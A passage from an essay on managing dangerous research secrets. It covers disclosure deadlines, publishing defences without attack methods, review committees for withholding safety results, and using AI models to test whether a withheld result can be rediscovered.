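Fixed publication deadlines, which are common for software flaws, put pressure on defenders and stop the holder from keeping a secret indefinitely. The survival formula gives a rough limit on their length. For a 90% chance that the secret lasts until the deadline, the deadline can be at most about six months away at a loss rate of 0.2 a year, five weeks at 1.1 and ten days at 4. Ten days might be long enough to fix a browser but not a power station's control system. Deadlines also work poorly when nobody has a defence,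 because the holder would be promising to publish the danger even if nobody could deal with it.

Publishing the defence without the attack method gives more people time to act. IBM did this when it built DES to resist differential cryptanalysis. The approach works best if the defence doesn't reveal what it protects against. The NSA's advice in December failed at this, since outsiders began guessing at the weak algorithm within a day.

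RAND's framework recommends a version of this for biological research of intermediate risk. Researchers rate the likelihood and the consequences of misuse from 1 to 5, and a grid converts the two scores into a recommendation. For a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2, the recommendation is to publish the results but leave out the methods and sensitive data. Researchers make one assessment before the project and another near its start, and repeat both at the end. According to the framework, such grids work badly for unlikely disasters, because a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance can get the same score.

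Lewis and colleagues also mention subtler forms of obscurity, such as not pointing out how someone could misuse a finding, or writing in jargon that only specialists understand. In 2018, they already doubted that these would keep working as science became more accessible. Anyone can now use an AI model to understand the jargon, so writing in it has probably lost most of its value as protection.

The holder is not always the best person to choose among these options. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that people with access to secrets gain status from it and so tend to see publication as a threat. He thought openness would make a country stronger even in purely military terms. A company may likewise call a result dangerous when it mainly wants to keep competitors from getting it.

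*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that a committee review each decision to withhold part of a safety study. The committee would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and an outside expert. Its members would sign an entry in a public log, and anyone could challenge the decision. But people could learn from the log that something worth hiding exists, so it suits results whose existence is already public better than those that nobody suspects.

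### Testing a secret with AI first

Before deciding whether to withhold a result, its holder could test how easily AI systems find it. The Cryptography Incident Review Group did something related before Anthropic's lattice papers came out, using AI models to improve the attack and estimate its cost. But its members already had the algorithm, so they were testing how usable it was, not whether anyone could rediscover it. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release. They can learn from these tests what a rival with a similar model might find, but not how hard a particular withheld result is to rediscover.

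A rediscovery test could borrow from the blind tests described earlier. Someone who doesn't know the answer would write several versions of the question, ranging from one an outsider might ask to one that includes every public hint. The holder would run each version many times on public models and on the strongest private model available. If the models succeed only with the hints, the holder should focus on keeping further hints from getting out. If a cheap public model succeeds with the outsider's question, skilled people looking for the result may already have it, and the holder should get defenders to work immediately.

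A run of failures would be much less informative. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of finding the secret in each independent attempt. There is a 55% chance that 30 attempts will all fail, which might lead the holder to conclude that the secret is safe. But a seeker who makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of finding it.

The holder should score each attempt by whether a competent person could use it to finish the work, and ignore how it is presented. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, for example, the conference would have rejected both of the agents' papers without reading them, because they ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine.

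The result of even a well-designed test would soon be out of date, so the holder would have to repeat the test after each major model release. A model may also fail because its safeguards block the question, when an open-weight model without them would have answered it. And the test doesn't measure the risk of a leak, or the chance that a human expert supplies the one idea the agents lack.

The test can endanger the secret. If it succeeds on another company's model, that company may receive both the question and the answer, and the agents' logs will contain another copy of the result. A holder with a very dangerous result would have to run the test on isolated computers, which for most people means an open-weight model. The best of those are behind the leading models, so the test would show what a seeker could have done several months ago.
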